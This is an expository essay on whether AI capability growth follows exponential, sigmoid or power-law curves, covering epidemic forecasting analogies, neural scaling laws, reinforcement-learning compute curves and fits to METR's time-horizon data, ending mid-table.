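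The same trade-off appears in real forecasts. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a flexible sigmoid to the second wave of SARS in Toronto in 2003, adding two days of data at a time. With data up to May 25, the estimated growth rate was 0.557 and the ceiling was 223 cases. Four days later, the growth rate had fallen to 0.236 and the ceiling had risen to 271. By June 6, the estimates had settled at 0.367 and 249. The interval around the May 25 ceiling estimate, 200 to 247 cases, excluded the later value of 249.

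A curve can fit the data well and still leave the ceiling uncertain. *Population Dynamics and Conservation Implications of the Naturally Rewilded Milu Deer* fitted a logistic curve to a growing deer population using two statistical methods. Both fits explained more than 98% of the variation. Their growth rates differed by 1.3%, but their ceilings differed by 8.7%. An exponential curve, which has no ceiling, fitted the same counts almost as well.

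Early data can still rule out low ceilings. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* simulated 22 measurements from the first five days of growth in small balls of cells, making them precise enough to estimate the growth rate about as well as 21 days of noisier data. These measurements put a lower bound on the ceiling, since it had to exceed the sizes already observed, but no upper bound.

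### Do fits place the ceiling too low?

Sandberg and colleagues warn that logistic fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at that point, so the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the present value. In their simulation of a spreading infection, later forecasts gave later inflection dates until the real inflection arrived. They recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth begins to slow very early.

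The forecaster Theodore Modis describes a similar bias in his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods. He says that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make the bias worse. He recommends trying several fits that weight the data differently, then favouring the one with the highest ceiling if there is good justification for it.

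The direction of the bias varies, however. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), a study of home solar panels, found the opposite bias to an earlier study, possibly because the two used different curves or fitting methods. A forecaster who always adjusts the ceiling upwards could therefore overcorrect. Still, an inflection point close to the last data point, such as the one Ge and colleagues found in METR's data, is weak evidence of a slowdown because fits often produce one anyway.

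Knowing one of a curve's constants in advance can help in estimating its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy measurements of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last taken when the curve had reached 27% of that ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

These averages make the task look easier than it is. The researchers assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. The true ceiling is 1, the middle of that range, so even uninformative data would have produced an average close to it. A forecaster of AI progress has no comparable upper limit to start from.

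### How late is late enough?

Ceiling estimates usually stabilize only after growth begins to slow. In the solar study, researchers removed the most recent months of data step by step and refitted the curve each time. The estimates converged only when the data extended past the peak in new installations. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found the same for Zika in Brazil, where the estimated size of the epidemic stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

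A turning point takes time to recognise even after it has happened. In Toronto, the one on May 24 became detectable on May 31. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that nobody can predict an epidemic's turning point with certainty, because small uncertainties grow extremely fast.

Forecasters disagree about whether to trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint. Modis cites a study he co-wrote, which fitted S-curves to simulated data 35,000 times. It produced tables of the uncertainty to expect in each constant, given the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data cover. These tables are useful if the process is logistic, but a forecaster can't use them to check whether it is.

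That assumption matters more than the amount of data. Sandberg and colleagues write the growth of a sigmoid as

rate of growth = k × H(y) × y

where k is the early growth rate and H(y) is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling. For a logistic curve, damping increases steadily from the start, so three perfect measurements would determine the whole curve. But suppose H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling. Growth is then perfectly exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period contain no information about the ceiling.

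Their infection model shows how this could happen. It divides the population into groups of 10% and 90% that differ in immunity and incubation period. Two versions of the outbreak follow the same path for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the larger group has little effect until then. A shortage of training data might similarly have almost no effect on AI progress until developers run out.

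Seeing the inflection point wouldn't fully determine the ceiling either. If the time horizon grew fastest when it was at 50 hours, a logistic curve would imply a ceiling of 100 hours. The Gompertz curve, another common sigmoid, has its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling, so it would imply a ceiling of 136 hours.

### How the scoring rule picks a winner

When several curves look plausible, forecasters usually compare how closely they match the data. The result depends heavily on how they measure a miss.

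Suppose four models have horizons of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 hours. One curve matches the first three exactly but gives 7 hours for the last. Another gives 0.3, 1, 2.2 and 5.2 hours. If we square the errors in hours and add them up, the totals are 4 for the first curve and 0.37 for the second, so the second fits better. If we take natural logarithms of the horizons before computing the errors, the totals are 0.11 and 1.7, so the first fits better.

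Measuring a fit's errors in hours gives most of the weight to the newest models, because a 50% error on a 5-hour horizon is fifty times as large as a 50% error on a 6-minute one. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is closer to a constant factor than to a fixed number of minutes, which is a reason to use logarithms. But a forecaster who cares mainly about the next few models might reasonably give more weight to recent ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with METR's exponential is unfair, because they fitted their sigmoid in hours while METR fitted its exponential in logarithms.

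The logistic curve also has an advantage because it has an extra constant. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic fit can never be worse than the best exponential fit to the same data, measured in the same way. Two common criteria add a penalty for each extra constant:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln(likelihood)

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln(likelihood)

Here p is the number of constants estimated from the data, n is the number of data points, and the likelihood measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. With 15 models, the logistic curve's extra constant adds 2 points to its AIC (Akaike information criterion) and 2.7 to its BIC (Bayesian information criterion). If errors follow a bell curve, the logistic fit has to reduce the total squared error by about 12% to get a lower AIC and 17% to get a lower BIC.

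When a series has reached only 5% of its ceiling, an exponential will usually outperform a logistic curve in a model comparison because it is simpler, even if the true curve is logistic. The exponential is then a sensible choice for a short forecast, but this result is not evidence that there is no ceiling.

A stricter test is to withhold some of the later data, fit each curve to the rest and compare the curves' predictions with the withheld data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, recommend this because a flexible curve can match noise in the data it was fitted to. Epoch AI used this test in its study of acceleration. But it can only compare curves over the range already observed. In the earlier example, the predictions of the curve with a ceiling of 100 hours and the curve with no ceiling differ by about 3% one period ahead. A forecaster could test both curves on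 that period and still not know which would be right three periods later.

The choice of models also matters because many analyses include only those that set a new record on release. If progress stopped for a year, no models would be added to the data, and a curve fitted to the existing points would show no plateau. Recording the best score available each day would reveal the flat stretch, but treating hundreds of repeated values as independent measurements would make a criterion like BIC greatly overstate the evidence for one curve over another. Record-setting models are also more likely to have had lucky results, so more frequent testing can raise the apparent frontier.

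### When gains are already shrinking

Once gains are shrinking, exponential growth no longer fits the data, but a ceiling may be just as hard to find. Suppose five successive models score 100, 141, 173, 200 and 224. A power law, 100 times the square root of the model's number, has no ceiling and matches these scores to the nearest point. An exponential approach to a ceiling of 335 gives 100, 140, 173, 201 and 224. The power law predicts 316 for the tenth model and 1,000 for the hundredth, while the curve with a ceiling predicts 291 and 335.

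The remaining gap to a ceiling might shrink as a power law or exponentially. Both models assume that a ceiling exists, but they differ in how quickly capability approaches it.

*Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) derives both exponential and power-law curves from a single model of how people learn a task. If a learner closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap in each unit of time, the gap shrinks exponentially. If the fraction instead depends on how much time has passed, the gap can follow a power law. For example, if the fraction at time t is c/t, the gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−c).

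### Practice curves and the effect of averaging

Psychologists have argued for decades about which curve describes how people speed up with practice. Early researchers favoured a power law. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that the curve is exponential, and that averaging many people's results made it look like a power law.

Averaging can do this even when each learner follows an exact exponential. Suppose three learners start with the same gap and close 50%, 10% and 1% of what remains in each session. Their average gap shrinks by 20% in the first session, 3.5% in the eleventh and 1% in the hundred-and-first. The faster learners eventually have almost nothing left to gain, so the slowest learner accounts for nearly all of the average gap.

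*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that averaging exponential learning curves over many learners gives an exact power law if the learning rates follow a gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive numbers. The average gap after n sessions is then proportional to (1 + n/c)^(−a), where a and c depend on how the rates are spread. An average over many AI skills could follow a power law for the same reason, even if progress on every skill were exponential.

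*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), by the same three psychologists and a colleague, compared the laws again using methods that account for some laws being more flexible than others. A clear majority of the types of experiment it examined supported a "delayed exponential", in which people improve slowly at first and then follow an exponential curve.

Averaging can't explain every power law. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) examined the time between successive failures separately for each individual. The researchers fitted a power law, an exponential and a straight line to all but the last interval, then used each to predict that interval. In all three datasets, the power law had the smallest error in more cases than either of the other two. Predicting one interval is a fair test of how well a curve forecasts the next step, but it provides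 little evidence about where the series ends.

### Learning curves in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have a similar dispute about how a model's error falls as it receives more training examples. Viering and Loog found that many studies favoured a power law with an added constant:

error = an^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of examples, a and b are positive, and c is the error that remains however large n gets.

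A power law is not always the best fit. In one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential had the lowest error on 64 and a power law on 13, though the researchers tested only how well the curves matched points already observed. Experiments with small neural networks produced exponential curves when the inputs were binary and power laws when they were real numbers. Another study found that a logarithm fitted best, but it did not test a power law with an added constant.

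The same learning method can produce an exponential curve on one problem and a power law on another. The nearest-neighbour method gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. With n training examples from two equally common, well-separated classes, its expected error is 2^(−n), which falls exponentially. In a version of the problem where the classes overlap, the error approaches one third, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1.5/n², a power law. Only the problem differs between the two cases, so a curve measured on one task does not reliably predict the curve on another.

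Viering and Loog also concluded that the power law was no more than a good candidate for large neural networks. Researchers had reported power laws over several orders of magnitude of data, but often without testing other curves.

Later work has not made it any easier to infer the cause of a slowdown from the curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* identifies three mechanisms that produce indistinguishable power laws: differences between learners, differences in how quickly parts of an error shrink, and a long list of rare situations that a learner meets one by one. Each mechanism has different implications for a forecast. If rare situations cause the slowdown, developers might speed up progress by deliberately collecting those cases, but that would do little if the power law came from averaging fast and slow learners.

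## Do returns to computing power follow a power law or a sigmoid?

To predict what a larger computing budget will buy, developers of language models also fit a power law with an added constant. What they usually predict is loss. Before each token of a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. As a function of computing power C, the law is

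L = E + aC^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. The term aC^(−b) is the reducible loss, which shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. E is the irreducible loss, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) equates with the entropy of natural text. Even a perfect predictor can't be sure which word a writer will choose next.

If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.891, which removes about 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the computing power (2^20).

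The exponent of 0.05 dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law over many orders of magnitude of computing power. Their law had no E term, so it set no lower limit on the loss. Ord discusses their figures in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added one. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

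L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes computing power of roughly 6ND. If a developer always divides the budget between N and D in the best way, the formula reduces to the simpler law, with b = αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann's team concluded that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter, and their own model, Chinchilla, outperformed larger ones. That advice has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the recorded model sizes and found that it survived sizeable errors.

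### Where is the floor?

Estimates of E are less settled. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 245 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart. After dropping five outliers, they estimated E at 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original paper. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the points and put E at about 1.91.

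These seemingly small differences matter when we estimate how much loss is left to remove. The table applies each formula to Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Fit | Floor E | Predicted loss of Chinchilla | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| Refit, 2024 | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| Refit, 2026 | 1.91 | 2.02 | 0.12 |

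The floor rose by about 13% between the first fit and the last, but the estimated room for improvement fell by half.

Forecasts for much larger budgets vary even more. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that matched each of four published collections of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest budget in the data. Depending on the collection, the most optimistic and pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard method hadn't found the best fit. But in a simulated example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

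Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the irreducible loss, E, can make exponents look less than half their true size. With E included, the Chinchilla data give an exponent for computing power of 0.16 to 0.18. A tenfold increase in computing power then removes 31 to 34% of the reducible loss instead of 11%.

Barkeshli and his co-authors also tested whether loss approaches its floor as a power law or exponentially, using small models trained on text and on random walks through artificial networks. As training data grew, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve over the range they tested, but it doesn't make the floor easier to find. They note that nobody can calculate the entropy of natural language independently, because there is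 no true model of language to calculate it from. In practice, researchers set the floor, E, to whatever constant makes the curve fit.

### Does a limit on prediction limit ability?

Even if we knew E exactly, we wouldn't know how capable a model could become, because loss is an average over all tokens and important abilities may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a model's probability of predicting it rises from 1% to 50%. The model now solves half of these problems instead of almost none. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 50, or about 3.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004, which would barely show on a chart.

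A perfect predictor of text would also have abilities that no person has. Scientific papers describe experiments before giving the results, so a model with the lowest possible loss would have to predict those results as well as the preceding text allows. Its remaining loss would come only from what is impossible to predict from that text.

This doesn't prove that useful ability is unlimited. Text may contain too little information about some skills, and a good predictor of human writing must predict its mistakes too. An ability might also depend on removing the last of the reducible loss, which could cost more than anyone can pay. The scaling law describes how hard it is to improve prediction, so a forecaster needs separate evidence of how better prediction affects performance on a task.

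### From loss to accuracy

Forecasters often make this connection in two steps. They use the scaling law to predict a future model's loss, then use results from existing models to convert the loss into accuracy on a task. Accuracy can't exceed 100% or fall far below the score from guessing, so a natural choice for the second step is a sigmoid:

accuracy = g + (1 − g)σ(k(M − L))

Here g is the accuracy from guessing, M is the loss at which a model's accuracy is halfway between g and 100%, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls.

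Over a modest range of budgets, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by a nearly constant amount. Accuracy is therefore approximately a sigmoid in the logarithm of computing power. When the score from guessing is zero, we can write this as

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C_mid is the computing power that gives 50% accuracy and B sets the steepness. If B is 0.5, successive tenfold increases might take a model from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and 91%.

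Rearranging the formula gives odds of success of (C/C_mid)^B, a power law with no ceiling. Whether returns follow a sigmoid or a power law therefore depends partly on whether we measure accuracy or odds.

The approximation breaks down over a long range, because the loss can't fall below E. With g at zero, the two-step method gives a maximum accuracy of σ(k(M − E)), which may be less than 100%. If M is 2 and k is 20, the maximum is 97% when E is 1.82 but only 86% when E is 1.91. A small error in estimating E can therefore make the method predict a limit on accuracy that doesn't exist.

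### Sigmoids in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers now rely on it heavily to improve reasoning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied its returns in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. They tested models on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted

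R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

This is the earlier sigmoid, stretched to run from a starting pass rate R₀ to a ceiling A.

Khatri and his colleagues also considered a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Like the sigmoid, it has a ceiling, but it falls without limit at small compute budgets, so a forecaster has to discard the early data. The team had little data to discard, since even their longest run gave them only about 75 measurements to fit. They also argued that sigmoids generally predict bounded scores better.

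The main reason for using a sigmoid was that it gave more stable forecasts than a power law. The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate levelled off near 65%.

| Data used for the fit | Ceiling from sigmoid | Ceiling from power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 64.5% | 100% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 64.5% | 74% |

The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to later data, such as that from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours gave a good forecast up to 45,000.

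These forecasts of a ceiling were much better than those in the epidemic and solar-panel studies, but the conditions were easier. The researchers kept the model, training method and type of problem fixed, and they extended the curves only two- or threefold. With B at about 1.7, as in the longest run, doubling the computing power late in training closes roughly 70% of the remaining gap, so a single experiment can show the curve flattening. Both curves had a ceiling, so the comparison tested where the ceiling was, not whether there was one. Khatri and colleagues point out that the sigmoid turns into the power law once C is far above C_mid.

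The ceiling also depended on the training method. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Even an exact measurement of the 52% ceiling would therefore have understated what reinforcement learning could achieve.

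In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and coding. Both curves fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used.

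The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the power law, which has no ceiling, than to the sigmoid. The other model's gains levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its later average score better. In both runs, forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

Cheng and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas are close approximations over a limited range. The logarithmic curve approximates the middle of the sigmoid. It eventually rises past 100%, so it must fail at some point on any test scored as a percentage. The first model's results therefore show only that its scores hadn't yet begun to level off.

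### What happens if budgets grow more slowly?

Progress can stay steady despite shrinking returns as long as computing power grows by a constant factor each year. The reducible loss then falls by a constant percentage each year, and the odds in the accuracy formula grow exponentially.

Yearly gains shrink when the growth of computing power slows. A developer that gains 10 points from every tenfold increase in computing power gains 5 points a year if its computing power grows about threefold a year. If it instead uses 1, 2, 3 and then 4 units in successive years, its gains are 3.0, 1.8 and 1.2 points. If this pattern continues, the gains shrink almost like the terms of the harmonic series, and their total has no limit. On a chart by date, this slowdown could easily look like an approaching ceiling, even though the relationship between computing power and score hasn't changed.

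*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizons. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers spend more computing power on experiments. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's computing power grew at roughly constant rates. Under these assumptions, the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of the horizon.

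The researchers checked one implication of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. The horizon rose roughly as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.45, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers consider this evidence limited.

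For their forecast, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which computing power stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030. On these assumptions, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

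A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time went from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings away would arrive 42 months late.

The most questionable assumption is that research labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software without more computing power. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. A stronger challenge comes from METR's later finding that the benchmark index for Anthropic's models began rising faster without faster growth in training compute. That counts against a strict link between training compute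 and capability, although Anthropic may have spent more on experiments.

### Is scaling a bad bargain?

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the scaling laws show very poor returns. On Kaplan's chart, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the computing power. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the computing power needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would usually call a method whose computing needs grow this fast intractable. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed by a factor of about three each year, but Ord points out that this applies at every level of accuracy and doesn't make the curve less steep. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that developers had halved the loss once but that after another two halvings, "probably it's game over".

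The size of the problem depends on which quantity we try to double or halve. The table uses exponents from Kaplan's law, the refit of the Chinchilla data and the time-horizon study.

| Improvement | Exponent | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halve total loss, assuming no floor | 0.05 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Halve reducible loss | 0.16 to 0.18 | About 50 to 75 times |
| Double the time horizon, with algorithms fixed | 0.45 | About 5 times |

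Adding a floor strengthens Ord's case if returns are measured by total loss, because with a floor, E, of 1.82, no amount of computing power can cut the loss from 3 to 1.5. Ord also takes the bend in the Chinchilla paper's curve on a logarithmic chart as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law, but Barkeshli and colleagues explain that a power law with a floor should bend in just this way. His case is weaker for the loss above the floor, which can still follow a straight line with a steeper slope than Kaplan's.

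None of these measures captures the value of an AI system. Ord accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than technical scores, and that developers could rationally pay thousands of times more for a system that might replace a large share of human labour. *The Scaling Paradox* therefore makes a claim about progress per unit of resources, while Ord calls progress over time impressive.

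*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of thresholds. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, it might be worth its price even though accuracy rises only with the logarithm of spending. The reply expresses uncertainty about whether such thresholds exist. They would have to be common to make scaling economical, because most everyday uses of AI don't justify a thousandfold increase in cost.

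Ord also sees reason to expect that better methods exist, because current ones are inefficient compared with people, who acquire general intelligence without reading the whole internet. If researchers found a method with much better returns, developers could apply it at once with the computing power they already have, and capability might jump well above any curve fitted to today's models.

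## Which curves fit the record of frontier AI models?

Frontier models are the most capable available at a given time. Their results, plotted by release date, reflect growing budgets and better algorithms as well as the returns to computing power. Forecasters have fitted exponentials, sigmoids and straight lines to this record, and some of those curves can now be checked against the results of newer models.

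### METR's exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of models' time horizons against release date, which means that the fitted horizons grow exponentially. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This interval is much narrower than the one for a typical model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, but an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon, so it has little effect on the slope.

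The trend already seemed to be steepening. OpenAI's o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was only about 70 days. But annotators estimated the task lengths on that benchmark and may have underestimated the easier tasks, which would exaggerate the growth.

In January 2026, METR (2026) used a revised set of tasks to estimate a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the change from earlier estimates came from revising the tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the ratio between the two grew by a factor of 3.6, or nearly two extra doublings, although neither model had changed. METR noted that the new doubling time was still within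 the confidence interval of the old one.

The slope of METR's time horizon trend changes less under reanalysis than individual horizons do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. Long tasks would then appear too short, and horizons may have grown faster than the chart shows.

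### A sigmoid for time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa's team had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error in the horizon. The last column gives the square root of that error, in minutes.

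| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

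The table is poor evidence about which shape is right. The single sigmoid had a large advantage because it was the only curve fitted to minimise the error shown. The two-part model with exponentials, in the bottom row, could have matched METR's error, because it reduces to an ordinary exponential like METR's when its second part is set close to zero. Its error is more than eight times as large because the researchers fitted it to different data.

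Ge and colleagues note that they also tested each curve on the same AI models used to fit it, and that their two-part curves have more constants than METR's. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim is to show how fragile such forecasts are. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes the same argument under a firmer title, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

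### Two kinds of ability

The two-part model separates a model's base ability from the extra ability it gains by learning to reason step by step:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

Here h is the time horizon, B is base ability, R is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the main version, B and R are sigmoid functions of the model's release date, and R is zero for any model not trained to reason. In the fit, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability has its own on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

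The researchers also proved a theorem about what happens when abilities multiply in this way. Suppose capability is a product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced, at least 2 units of time apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and α is the spacing. At first, every sigmoid is growing exponentially, so the product grows roughly as e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points it continues to rise steeply, following roughly

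exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling and begins to level off. A forecaster could therefore see rapid growth until the last component stops growing.

Growth does slow down before that point, as an example with three sigmoids and a spacing of 4 shows.

| Period | Capability at the end, as a share of the ceiling | Multiplied by |
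|---|---|---|
| Time 0 to 4 | 0.0003% | 81,000 |
| Time 4 to 8 | 0.9% | 2,900 |
| Time 8 to 12 | 49% | 56 |
| Time 12 to 16 | 98% | 2 |

On an ordinary chart, this product of sigmoids looks explosive until time 12. On a logarithmic chart, it bends downwards throughout, because each sigmoid that levels off stops contributing to the growth rate. Doubling times should therefore get longer, but the ones METR estimates have become shorter. The fitted model can match this faster growth because it adds reasoning as a new factor, starting with o1-preview in September 2024. A product of sigmoids can keep growing exponentially only if new components keep being added, and Ge and colleagues agree that the forecast depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

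OpenAI's figures for the prediction loss of its base models provide a check on the first component. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which fits the idea that base ability had levelled off. But the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's is far lower than GPT-5.2's, so the plateau was temporary. However, OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.

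### How did the forecasts do?

Claude Opus 4.6 soon provided a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

This is well above the single sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best model in June 2025, o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be roughly four hours, below even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model released was so far above the curve.

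The change in METR's tasks makes the miss less clear. If we raise the sigmoid's ceiling by 55%, as METR did with GPT-5's horizon, it becomes about six hours, which is inside the interval. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and placed its horizon at 16 hours or more, which is much clearer evidence of a miss. The single sigmoid was wrong as a forecast, although its creators never presented it as one.

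The two-part model is harder to reject. METR's original trend gives a horizon of about five hours in July 2026, and the two-part model's forecast for that date should be similar. Its reasoning component would then be only slightly past half its ceiling, so the remaining rise could roughly double the horizon, to about ten hours. Mythos Preview's horizon is longer than that too, but only slightly above the two-part model's ceiling if the change in tasks raised that ceiling by half.

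METR's exponential also predicted too low a horizon for Opus 4.6, which appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the original growth rate predicts a little over six hours for Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of four months predicts about seven and a half. Both figures lie inside Opus 4.6's confidence interval, so we can't tell from this result whether the trend has accelerated. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

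### Beyond 16 hours

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it was using at the time. Cotra explains that the set contains few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for these are more often guesses. The best models also complete nearly all of the shorter tasks, so these do little to separate them. Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

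Suppose the set had ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. By METR's formula, with β set to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete five of them on average, and a model with a 32-hour horizon between six and seven. Luck would typically change either result by one or two tasks. The results could therefore look much the same whether the horizon had stopped growing at 16 hours or had doubled to 32.

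METR added much longer tasks in its update of November 2026, though the human times for these are estimates. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues write in the update's title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

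Records of real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
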